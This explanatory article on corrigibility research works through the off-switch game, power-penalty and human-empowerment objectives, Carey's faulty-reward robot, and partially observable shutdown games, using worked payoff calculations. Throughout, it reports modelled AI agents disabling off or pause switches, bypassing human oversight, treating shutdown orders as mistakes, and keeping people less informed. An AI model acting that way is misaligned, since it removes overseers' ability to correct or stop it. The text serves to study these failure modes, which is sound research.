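They tested the idea in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents make soup for a shared reward. Both can use a nearby pot, so one agent can spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. Each agent also has a private pot farther away. The agents can make nine soups per episode if they use the shared pot and eight if they use only their private pots. In a more dangerous version, mixing the wrong ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

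| Version and objective | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Kitchen, with penalty | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, with penalty | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In both versions the agents gave up about 10 per cent of the task reward and became much less vulnerable to each other. A simpler training method, which inserts hostile moves at random, did not work reliably in the explosion version, where λ was so small that such moves almost never occurred. Li and Dennis's theory covers agents with conflicting goals, but all their experiments used a shared reward.

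For an agent with an off switch, the penalty would make matters worse, because a person who can switch off a robot has the kind of power over it that this objective penalises. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step at γ = 0.9 and nobody ever presses the switch. Without the penalty, it has no reason to disable the switch, because it would lose a step of work. With the penalty, it loses 9λ at every step it keeps the switch, since the person could always take away future work worth 9. If it discounts the penalty like other rewards, keeping the switch is worth 10 − 90λ and disabling it is worth 9, so it disables the switch once λ exceeds about 0.011. To protect people, a designer would have to penalise the robot's power over them instead.

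### Rewarding people's power

Another approach is to make human power the machine's goal. In the objective proposed by Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the robot receives no reward for a task and does not try to work out what people want. It tries to keep them able to achieve whatever they might want. The calculation goes as follows:

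1. A goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For every possible goal g, the robot estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it, allowing for human mistakes and for the robot's own behaviour.
2. The person's power, in bits, is W = log₂ Σ V(g)², where the sum runs over all the goals. Somebody who can reliably choose any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. The square favours reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit and a choice between two different coin tosses as 0.
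3. To combine people, the robot adds up 2 to the power of −W for everyone and tries to keep the total low. This gives priority to those with the least power. Reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 is never worthwhile, however much power it gives to another person who already has 1 bit.
4. The robot adds up the results over time with a discount factor, and prefers actions with higher totals without always taking the highest. This "soft" maximisation is a precaution against errors in the measure.

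Removing or confining people directly lowers the robot's score under this objective. The robot also has reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the world was tiny, with one simulated person and no opportunity for the robot to gain at that person's expense.

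Their successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from axioms and leaves larger tests to future work. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several possible side effects. The robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if this helped them coordinate, or become more powerful than the people it is helping. A convenient but inaccurate model of the world could also lead it into "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

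The paper also analyses a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either. For most parameter values, the robot disables only the destroy button, because a pause interrupts its help to people while destruction ends it permanently. If people depend on it heavily, or are likely to pause it often, it may disable the pause button as well. Like the coffee robot, this robot protects itself only for the sake of its task, which here is to give people power. Since it forms no beliefs about what people want, it cannot treat their wish to destroy it as evidence that it is doing something wrong.

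## The off-switch game

Unlike Heitzig and Potham's robot, the robot in "The Off-Switch Game" can learn from a person's wish to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote the paper in 2016 and published it in 2017 at IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference. The robot aims to maximise a person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. If the person presses the switch only when the robot's plan is bad, the robot does best to leave the switch working.

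Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper grew out of earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues on making an agent neutral about shutdown, and out of Stuart Russell's discussions with AI researchers, many of whom did not recognise that a machine with a task has an incentive to stay switched on. The game is a small case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

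### The rules

The robot has a plan that would give the human a utility of U. The human knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can bypass the human and carry out the plan. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can defer, which means telling the human about the plan and waiting. The human then either permits the plan or presses the switch.
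- It can switch itself off.

Shutdown has a utility of 0, so U is positive if the human prefers the plan to shutdown and negative otherwise. The payoffs are:

| Robot's choice | If the human would press the switch | If the human would permit the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. The robot decides whether the human gets to use the switch. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the aim was to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, which requires the model to include an option without oversight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot that serves the human still needs a switch, because even if it knew the human's utility function, it might not know some fact about the world that makes its plan disastrous.

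Let π(U) be the probability that the human permits a plan with utility U. Deferring is then worth E[π(U) · U], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between this and the better of its other two options:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Suppose the robot believes that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Bypassing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and switching off is worth 0. If the human never makes a mistake, the plan goes ahead only when U is +10, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ is 7 − 1 = 6.

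### Why uncertainty about reward usually changes nothing

As noted earlier, an agent in an ordinary MDP can treat the average of the candidate reward functions as the true one. This is because the value of a policy is f · r, its discounted visits multiplied by the rewards. If the agent is unsure about r but the visits f do not depend on it, then

E[f · r] = f · E[r]

Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and it cannot find out which. It should behave exactly as if it were certain the plan is worth 1. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proves the general result for finite MDPs, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the proof to continuous state spaces.

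The replacement fails if the agent observes something that depends on the reward and acts differently as a result. In the off-switch game, the human's decision depends on U, so whether the plan goes ahead depends on U as well. The value of deferring then has two parts:

E[π(U) · U] = E[π(U)] · E[U] + Cov(π(U), U)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the human's permission coincides with high utility. If the human's decision is random, like lightning striking the robot, the covariance is 0 and only the first term is left. As before, that term cannot exceed the value of the better option, bypassing or switching off.

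In the example, if the human permits the plan at random 70 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.7, which is less than the 1 from bypassing. If the human permits it exactly when U is +10, deferring is worth 7. The human presses the switch equally often in both cases, so the difference of 6.3, which is the covariance, comes entirely from when the human presses it.

### Theorem 1: a human who makes no mistakes

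Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the human rational if they permit the plan when U is at least 0 and press the switch otherwise. To see what deferring to such a human gains, compare it with each of the alternatives:

1. Deferring and bypassing lead to different results only if the human presses the switch, which happens only when U is negative. The human then gets 0 instead of a loss. In the example, this is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6.
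2. Deferring and switching off lead to different results only if the human permits the plan. The human then gets U, which is at least 0. In the example, this is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Δ is the smaller of these two gains. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, both gains are above 0 and deferring is strictly better. This is Theorem 1, and it holds for any probability distribution over U.

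The robot therefore has a reason to defer even if it is almost sure that its plan is good, though the reason can be very weak. Russell has an example in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for someone without knowing how much they would like it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through two versions:

| Robot's belief about U | Chance that U is positive | Bypass | Defer | Δ |
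|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

In the second case, the robot gains so little by asking that it would book the room without asking if the time lost to the question lowered the person's utility by even 1 unit.

### Deferring as a way to get information

Theorem 1 resembles a result in decision theory that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose that somebody has to choose an action and can first make a free observation. For each possible observation, the best action in light of it is at least as good as the action they would have chosen without it. Averaging over the observations gives

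average of the best expected utility after observing ≥ best expected utility without observing

So free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and it raises the value if some observation would change the decision. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's response whether U is positive or negative. Without this information, the robot bypasses, for an expected value of 1. With it, the robot would carry out the plan if U is +10 and switch off if U is −20, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

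Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the two arguments as "exactly analogous". Neth points out that the analogy is imperfect, because a robot that defers gives up the decision as well as receiving information. This makes no difference if the human never makes mistakes, because the human then chooses what a fully informed robot would have chosen. But if the human can be wrong, the robot may prefer to learn the human's answer without being bound by it.

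### When the human sometimes makes mistakes

Suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whatever U is. The plan goes ahead with probability 1 − ε if it is good and with probability ε if it is bad, so deferring in the example is worth

0.7 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.3 × ε × 20 = 7 − 13ε

Bypassing is still worth 1, so the robot defers when ε is below 6/13, or about 0.46. It gains by deferring even to someone who decides only a little better than a coin toss, because both outcomes are fairly likely and the bad one is very bad.

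A robot that is certain of its plan behaves quite differently. If it is sure that U is +10, deferring is worth 10 × (1 − ε) and bypassing is worth 10:

| Human's error rate | Unsure robot: defer | Unsure robot: bypass | Certain robot: defer | Certain robot: bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A robot that is certain of U will bypass the human at an error rate of 0.1, or at any other rate above 0. At 0 it is indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as a corollary that deferring is optimal for such a robot only if the human is rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot a message about their preferences. If the human can make mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain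 about what the human wants.

The highest error rate that a robot will tolerate has a simple formula. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which the plan is good, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad. Deferring is worth G(1 − ε) − Lε, which is better than both alternatives when

ε < min(G, L) / (G + L)

Here G is 7 and L is 6, which gives a limit of 6/13. The limit is never above one half, and it falls towards 0 as the robot becomes more confident. For the robot that is 90 per cent sure about the hotel, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so if the person's error rate is above about 1.2 per cent, the robot books the room without asking.

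The robot's incentive to defer also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate the value of deferring with separate error rates for good and bad plans. Applied to the example, their method gives 7 × (1 − e₁) − 6 × e₂, where e₁ is the chance that the human stops a good plan and e₂ the chance that they permit a bad one. If the human never stops a good plan, deferring is better than bypassing for every e₂ below 1, because the human blocks some bad plans and no good ones. The robot therefore has a reason to bypass only if the human sometimes stops good plans. In the example, a human who never permits a bad plan would have to stop more than 6/7 of the good ones, or about 86 per cent, before the robot preferred to bypass them.

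### Theorem 2: information against interference

People are more likely to make mistakes about things that hardly matter to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human, who permits a plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable the human is. At β = 0 the human is rational, and as β grows their decisions approach coin tosses. At β = 5, for example, the human permits a plan with U = −1 about 45 per cent of the time, but one with U = −20 less than 2 per cent of the time. The robot with the plan worth +10 or −20 would defer to such a human until β reached about 95, when they would stop the good plan 47 per cent of the time and permit the bad one 45 per cent of the time.

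Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². In that case

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

The last term is the loss the robot would expect if the human's interventions were random. C is a correction, in which the human overrides what the robot would have done by itself. If μ is positive, the robot would have carried out the plan, so the human corrects it by pressing the switch. If μ is negative, the robot would have switched itself off, so the human corrects it by letting it go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, and |μ| is the average loss each correction would cause if corrections were independent of U.

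The other term is the value of the information in the human's decision. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the human is to permit a plan when its utility is slightly higher. E[π′] is its average over the utilities the robot considers possible, and it is large if the human distinguishes well between good and bad plans in that range. Multiplying it by σ² accounts for how much the robot still has to learn. If σ is 0, the robot has nothing to learn, and only the cost of interference remains.

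The proof uses an identity for normal distributions known as Stein's lemma, which implies that Cov(π(U), U) = σ² · E[π′]. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the value of deferring gives

E[π(U) · U] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′]

Subtracting μ if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative, gives the expression for Δ. The normal distribution is needed only to turn the covariance into σ² · E[π′]. For any other belief, Δ is the covariance minus |μ| · Pr(C). In the example with an error-free human, the covariance is 6.3, μ is 1 and the human presses the switch with probability 0.3, so Δ is 6.3 − 0.3 = 6, as before. This general form matters because normal beliefs and this particular pattern of human error are often unnatural assumptions, as Wängberg and colleagues object.

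To see how the two terms trade off against each other, suppose the robot expects its plan to be worth 10. The human perceives U with a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10, and permits the plan if it seems worth more than 0.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Value of information | Cost of interference | Δ | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | −1.5 | bypass |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | bypass |
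| 20 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | defer |

The human makes the same kind of error in every row. As the robot becomes less sure of U, it expects more corrections, but it also expects more of them to be right. At σ = 10, if the human perceived U perfectly, the robot would have a reason to defer, with Δ = 0.8.

Some general results follow from the formula. If μ is 0, interference loses no value on average, so the robot does at least as well by deferring, however noisy the human is. If E[π′] is negative, meaning that the human tends to stop better plans more often, the robot should never defer. When Δ is negative, the robot bypasses the human if μ is positive and switches itself off if μ is negative.

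### A toddler in a self-driving car

In some situations we would want the robot to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car knows very well that it should drive safely to the school, so σ is small and μ is positive. The toddler has little idea whether the car is driving badly or how to respond if it is, so β is large. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. This argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

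Adults can be in a similar position for a few seconds at a time. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a self-driving car should sometimes not wait for its passenger to decide, because a passenger who has just looked up from something else may judge the road worse than the car does. Wängberg and colleagues mention stock trading, where a person cannot process the data in the milliseconds available.

The formula does not distinguish these cases from one in which the robot is wrongly sure of itself, because both σ and β describe what the robot believes. A robot that is far too confident, or that badly underestimates the person's competence, will treat an adult with a good reason to stop it like the toddler in the car.

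### The designer's trade-off

Uncertainty encourages a robot to defer, but in a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. In the simulation, a designer builds a robot for customers whose preferences vary, and the robot receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can keep the robot uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is. This strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

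The loss arises because a robot has to decide which plan to propose. Suppose that one of several plans is worth +10 and all the others are worth −20, that the robot's evidence points to the right plan 70 per cent of the time, and that the human makes no mistakes. A robot that has learned to ignore its evidence proposes a plan at random:

| Robot | Value of deferring | Advantage of deferring over bypassing |
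|---|---|---|
| Uses its evidence | 7 | 6 |
| Ignores it, two plans | 5 | 10 |
| Ignores it, ten plans | 1 | 18 |

With ten plans, the robot that ignores its evidence has three times as strong a reason not to bypass the human, but the human rejects nine out of ten of its proposals and gets little use from the robot.

Too little uncertainty causes a different problem. Suppose the plan is good with probability 0.7, but the robot puts the probability at 0.99. If the human's error rate is 0.1, the robot expects 9.7 from bypassing and about 8.9 from deferring, so it bypasses. Overconfidence therefore makes the robot hard to correct when correction would help most. In this example, bypassing achieves only 1 on average, while deferring would have achieved 5.7.

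The game has influenced how people think about designing AI systems. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, and expects this to make them "more robust, controllable, and deferential". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) cites the game in arguing that an AI assistant should remain uncertain about what its user wants and preserve the user's means of redirecting or stopping it.

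Both recommendations are hard to carry out because the designer has to make the machine's uncertainty about human preferences accurate, not just large. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that existing inference methods could not do this well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat, and so did not expect that building the AI systems of the time as players of such games would meaningfully reduce existential risk. Hadfield-Menell saw the games mainly as tools for analysis.

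## What happens when the off-switch game's assumptions are relaxed

In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of its plan always does well to defer to a human who makes no mistakes. This result holds whatever the robot believes about the plan's utility U, but it also assumes that the robot has a correct model of the human, values what it can learn, knows nothing relevant that the human does not, and has no other way to find out what the human wants.

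### Any beliefs and any error rates

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived their formula for error-prone humans using normally distributed beliefs. Wängberg and colleagues allow any belief, and find that the robot's choice depends on five numbers:

- p, the probability that the plan is good (U is at least 0)
- g, the plan's average utility if it is good
- b, the average loss if it is bad, written here as a positive number
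- r₊, the probability that the human permits a good plan
- r₋, the probability that the human stops a bad plan

Their main theorem gives the value of each option:

| Robot's choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Bypass | pg − (1 − p)b |
| Defer | p·r₊·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)b |

The published theorem has r₋ in the last row where the proof has 1 − r₋, and the proof is right. Subtracting one row from the other shows that bypassing is better than deferring exactly when

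p(1 − r₊)g > (1 − p)r₋b

The left side is the value of the good plans the human would block, and the right side is the damage the human would prevent by blocking bad plans. In the earlier example, the plan was worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. If the human permits 60 per cent of good plans and blocks 90 per cent of bad ones, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is 5.4, so the robot defers.

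Game theory normally assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as a rational one with the opposite utility function. The robot faces, with some probability, a partner who wants what is good for the human, and otherwise an opponent who wants the reverse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticises this as artificial because people who make mistakes are not trying to make things worse. The objection does not change the numbers, because a human with only two options can err only by choosing the worse one, as the opponent would.

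A more serious limitation is that the theorem multiplies an average error rate by an average utility. This is correct only if the human is as likely to misjudge a slightly good plan as a very good one. Suppose that good plans are worth +1 or +19 with equal probability, and that the human blocks half of the first kind and none of the second. The average is still 10 and the human permits 75 per cent of good plans, so the formula gives 0.7 × 0.75 × 10 = 5.25 for the good plans that go ahead. Their true value is 6.83, because the human blocks only plans worth +1. The five numbers therefore understate the case for deferring to people who make most of their mistakes about plans with little at stake.

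*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game further, to two probabilities, that the human prefers the plan and that the human acts rationally. If a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot should defer when the human is more likely than the robot to be right.

### A robot with an error in its reward function

All these calculations assume that the robot has correctly described what it is uncertain about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in that description. The off-switch game is part of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework.

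In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the robot assumes that the human recommends the better one at least 99 per cent of the time. Usually the robot infers θ from the recommendation and acts accordingly.

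One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value of 1, so if the human recommends the safe action, the robot concludes that the human has made a mistake. It takes the risky action anyway, and the human loses 50 in half of the games with this robot. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the human loses an average of 1.05 per game across all robots.

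Adding a shutdown button partway through the risky route does not help, since the faulty robot interprets an order to shut down as another human mistake. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey that order, the human can always recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores the advice. This strategy earns the human 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take another route that avoids the button, the faulty robot takes it, and the human again loses on average.

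Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut down, so the human gets nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expects from continuing works only if the robot loses a little by avoiding the button. If it gains anything instead, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, it still avoids the button.

Theorem 1 does not apply in these cases, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs include the truth. An obvious remedy is to make the robot doubt its own code. If the faulty robot assigned even a 1 per cent probability to the correct formula, a recommendation of the safe action would raise that probability to about 50 per cent. The robot would then value the risky action at about −11 and follow the advice.

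This works for a sign error that somebody anticipated. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including errors in its prior beliefs and discount rate, and that exact reasoning over all these possibilities is intractable. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed that a robot obey for a set number of steps and check whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has others. People need an off switch most when something unforeseen has gone wrong, so Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module than on the robot's entire model being correct.

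The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a robot should treat a shutdown order as evidence. Milli and colleagues thought it should, because a robot that obeys every mistaken order is less useful. Their argument holds if the robot's model is sound, but the person giving the order may not know whether it is.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, list four conditions that together ensure that a CIRL robot shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to:

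- The robot can work out the human's private information from what it observes.
- The robot can reliably shut itself down.
- The human never requests shutdown when it is not needed.
- Apart from that private information, the robot observes everything the human does.

All of this concerns a robot that is already trying to do what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine this aim is a difficult open problem.

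### Agents that would rather not know

A robot with a correct model might still decline to ask. One of two reasons Neth gives is that the robot may not value learning. Good's theorem is that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation for an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by r(P). P is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. This is ordinary expected utility if r(P) = P, while an agent with r(P) = P² is cautious.

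To see how such an agent can refuse information, take the plan worth +10 or −20 again, with a human who errs 30 per cent of the time. If the robot defers, it gets −20 with probability 0.09, 0 with probability 0.42 and +10 with probability 0.49. Deferring is worth 3.1 to an ordinary robot, but to the cautious one it is worth

−20 + 0.91² × 20 + 0.49² × 10 = −1.0

Bypassing is worth −5.3 to the cautious robot and switching off is worth 0, so it switches itself off without asking. It would do the same even if it were free to ignore the answer. It can predict that after hearing an approval it would value the plan at 1.4 and carry it out, so it prefers not to hear the answer.

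This robot fails safely only because shutdown is the safe option. If the plan were certain to be worth 0 and shutdown could be worth either +10 or −20, as might be the case for a machine that keeps a patient alive, the same robot would bypass the human.

Neth also considers agents with imprecise credences. These agents use a set of probability distributions because they lack the evidence to choose a single one. If such an agent dislikes ambiguity, it too may avoid information. One reply is that designers should not build agents of these kinds. Neth answers that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want machines that act for them to be the same.

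An agent also cannot be certain that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and a physical machine can malfunction. Neth argues that an advanced agent would know this, and that any doubt about its updating can make refusing free information rational in some situations.

These arguments apply when the human's answers can mislead the robot, or when the robot decides for itself after hearing them. They matter less if the human never errs and the human's decision takes effect automatically. Deferring then gives the larger of U and 0 whatever the value of U, so even a very cautious robot has no reason not to defer, and faults in its updating cannot change the result.

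### Misleading answers

Neth's other reason applies even to an ideal expected utility maximiser. A robot called Rob is considering the hotel booking whose value to Alice is uniform between −10 and 90. With probability ε, Alice's answer is the opposite of her true preference. As calculated earlier, Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Neth compares booking and deferring with a third option, in which Rob hears the answer but remains free to ignore it:

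| Chance of a misleading answer | Book without asking | Defer | Hear the answer, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 38.5 | 40 |

If Alice errs 2 per cent of the time, her refusal lowers the chance that she would like the hotel from 90 to about 16 per cent. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she did not, so booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Rob therefore listens to her and books anyway. Good's theorem still holds, because listening never lowers the expected value of Rob's decision, but it gives him no reason to obey her.

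A misleading answer could come from a noisy microphone, but also from lying, self-deception or a strategic reason to hide a preference. Neth doubts that designers could solve this by making Rob assume that people always reveal their preferences, because a machine with such a poor model of human psychology would do badly at many tasks.

Neth accepts that Rob can be rational not to defer when Alice's answer is less reliable than Rob's own judgement, but only if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers seemed not to need a correct reward function, as long as the robot was uncertain. If Rob's deference depends on its prior, designers need a good prior over human preferences instead, which may be just as hard to specify.

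Neth also rejects the reply that failures to defer would be rare, because a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic and misleading signals are common in ordinary life. The example supports only a limited conclusion, since with ε at 2 per cent Rob's decision not to defer leaves Alice no worse off on average if Rob's beliefs are accurate. The decision becomes dangerous when combined with the kind of error that Carey describes.

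### When the robot knows something the human does not

Alice knows everything relevant to the hotel booking, but a capable machine may have information that its user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the AI assistant separate observations. It still assumes that both want the same outcome, that asking carries no penalty and that the human is perfectly rational.

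In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains code to delete the files. This is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The payoffs from running the code are:

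| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

The assistant can run the code, ask the person whether to run it, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. If it always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code is equally likely to yield +3 or −5, which averages −1. A person with version 2.0 agrees, because the equally likely payoffs are −1 and +5, which average +2. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

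The assistant has nine possible policies. If the person responds to each as well as possible, the average payoffs are:

| | Modern: run | Modern: ask | Modern: switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy: run | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Legacy: ask | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Legacy: switch off | 0.00 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as when the assistant always asks. The improvement comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused to run for fear of a crash that the assistant knows will not happen.

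Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal policy for the assistant always defers if the person knows everything the assistant knows, but that some optimal policy never defers if the assistant knows everything the person knows. Neither result requires the person or the assistant to know the full state of the world.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second version of the game, the operating system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is of type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely:

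| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A person who sees only the first digit of the version number lets the code run on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. The assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. A person who sees the full version number also lets the code run on version 1.1, where running it is worth +0.5 on average. If the assistant asked about code A, the person would now allow it on version 1.1, where it is worth −2, and block it on version 1.0, where it is worth +1. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant defers only half the time.

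Better information never lowers the best achievable payoff if both players can coordinate their policies, but it can if the person ignores what the assistant's question implies about the code. In an example from Garber and colleagues, giving such a person more information lowers their average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so the assistant would do better to keep them less informed.

### Limited communication

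The natural remedy in the File Deletion Game is for the assistant to tell the person which code it has. It can then always ask, and the average payoff rises to 2. More generally, always deferring is optimal if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But a machine that has processed a lot of data can tell a person only a small part of it. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant a slightly larger vocabulary can make it defer less.

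The game below is adapted from the published example, with slightly different payoffs because always asking does equally well in the original once the assistant has the additional message. The assistant sees the column, the person sees the row, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | +5 | −2 |
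| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

| Messages available | Best policy for the assistant | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | always ask | 2.50 |
| Two | run C without asking; ask about A and B and say which it is | 3.25 |
| Three | always ask and say which code it is | 3.58 |

With two messages, the assistant cannot give each code its own message. It does best to use them for A and B, where the person most needs to know which code it is, and to handle C without asking. If it always asked, two codes would have to share a message, and the best average payoff would be 3.17.

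In all these games, the assistant avoids oversight because doing so gives the person a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function may omit things people care about, perhaps including having a say in what happens. They do not know how often such situations arise in practice, but their examples show that a machine can avoid shutdown without having a conflicting goal or rating human judgement as poor.

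### Other ways to learn what the human wants

In the original game, the robot's only source of information about U is the human's decision. According to Clark, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and only then decide.

For example, if the human errs 10 per cent of the time about the plan worth +10 or −20, deferring to them is worth 5.7. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch and learn from the human's past choices whether the plan is good, with an error rate of 5 per cent. By the same formula, 7 − 13ε, this is worth 6.35, so the robot disables the switch. It is as uncertain about the plan as before, but it can now resolve that uncertainty without deferring to the human.

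The human's answers can have a similar effect if the same decision comes up again. Suppose the human, who errs 10 per cent of the time, permits the plan once. This raises the probability that the plan is good from 70 to 95.5 per cent. Bypassing the human is then worth 8.64 and deferring 8.50, so a robot that considers only the next decision stops asking after a single approval.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models this kind of learning. Before the robot acts, the human sends it a list of preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility function, then implements a new option, defers, or keeps the status quo.

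In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The paper concludes that designers should avoid learning methods that do not represent uncertainty. This advice is good but insufficient, because Carey's faulty robot was uncertain about θ and still ignored the human.

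Asking may also lower the payoff. In that case, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never asks, even if the human makes no mistakes.

The model also covers people who cannot tell which of two options they prefer. If their utilities differ by less than some limit, the human answers that either will do. The paper then assigns deferring a set of two payoffs, one for each option, and subtracts a small penalty for the imprecise answer. Suppose that a new recipe is slightly better (+2) with probability 0.98 and ruins the meal (−20) with probability 0.02, and that the human cannot detect differences smaller than 3. With a penalty of 0.1, the comparison is:

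| Robot's choice | Value |
|---|---|
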